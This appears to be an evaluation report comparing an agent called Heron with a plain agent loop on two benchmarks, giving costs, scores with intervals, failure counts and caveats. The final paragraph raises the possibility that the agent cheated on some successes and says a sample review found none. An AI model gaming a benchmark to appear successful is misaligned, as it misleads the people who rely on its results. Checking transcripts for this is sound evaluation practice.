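On 1 December 2026, a million tokens cost $2.00 for new input, $0.20 for stored input and $10.00 for output. The final tests cost $2,640 in total. Before that, the developers spent about $800 trying 12 versions of Heron's prompt on 60 other items. They did not tune the plain loop. The cost of training Quill-2 is unknown.

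**Aggregation and uncertainty.** Scores are percentages of successful attempts, with 95% intervals in brackets. The average gives each benchmark half of the weight.

| | Heron | Plain loop | Heron's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendwell | 62.0 (55.7 to 68.3) | 58.0 (51.6 to 64.4) | 4.0 (0.3 to 7.7) |
| Deskwright | 45.0 (36.9 to 53.1) | 47.0 (38.9 to 55.1) | −2.0 (−7.1 to 3.1) |
| Average | 53.5 (48.3 to 58.7) | 52.5 (47.3 to 57.7) | 1.0 (−2.2 to 4.2) |

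The intervals are for generalized accuracy. The developers averaged the five attempts at each item, clustered the Mendwell results by repository and compared the agents item by item. The intervals for Heron's benchmark accuracy are 60.3 to 63.7 on Mendwell and 42.3 to 47.7 on Deskwright.

Heron solved 88 of the 200 bugs in all five attempts and 152 at least once. It completed 25 of the 100 office tasks in all five attempts and 65 at least once. Of its 380 Mendwell attempts counted as failures, 301 ended with a wrong repair, 52 at the token limit, 19 at the time limit and 8 with a machine fault. The developers publish every item score and an encrypted archive of the transcripts.

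Heron's lead on Mendwell is weak evidence that planning helps. Its *p*-value is 0.035, but a standard correction for testing two benchmarks requires a value below 0.025. The developers also tuned only Heron, so the lead may come from the tuning or the debugging procedure instead of the planning step. If the lead is real, Heron costs 52 cents more per attempt and fixes four more bugs per 100 attempts, which works out to $13 for each additional bug.

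The results apply to one model, and Heron's own developers ran the tests. The Mendwell bugs are public and older than Quill-2, so the model's training data may have included the repairs. The developers read 50 randomly chosen transcripts of successful attempts and found no cheating, but a sample of that size cannot rule out cheating in up to about 6% of successes.
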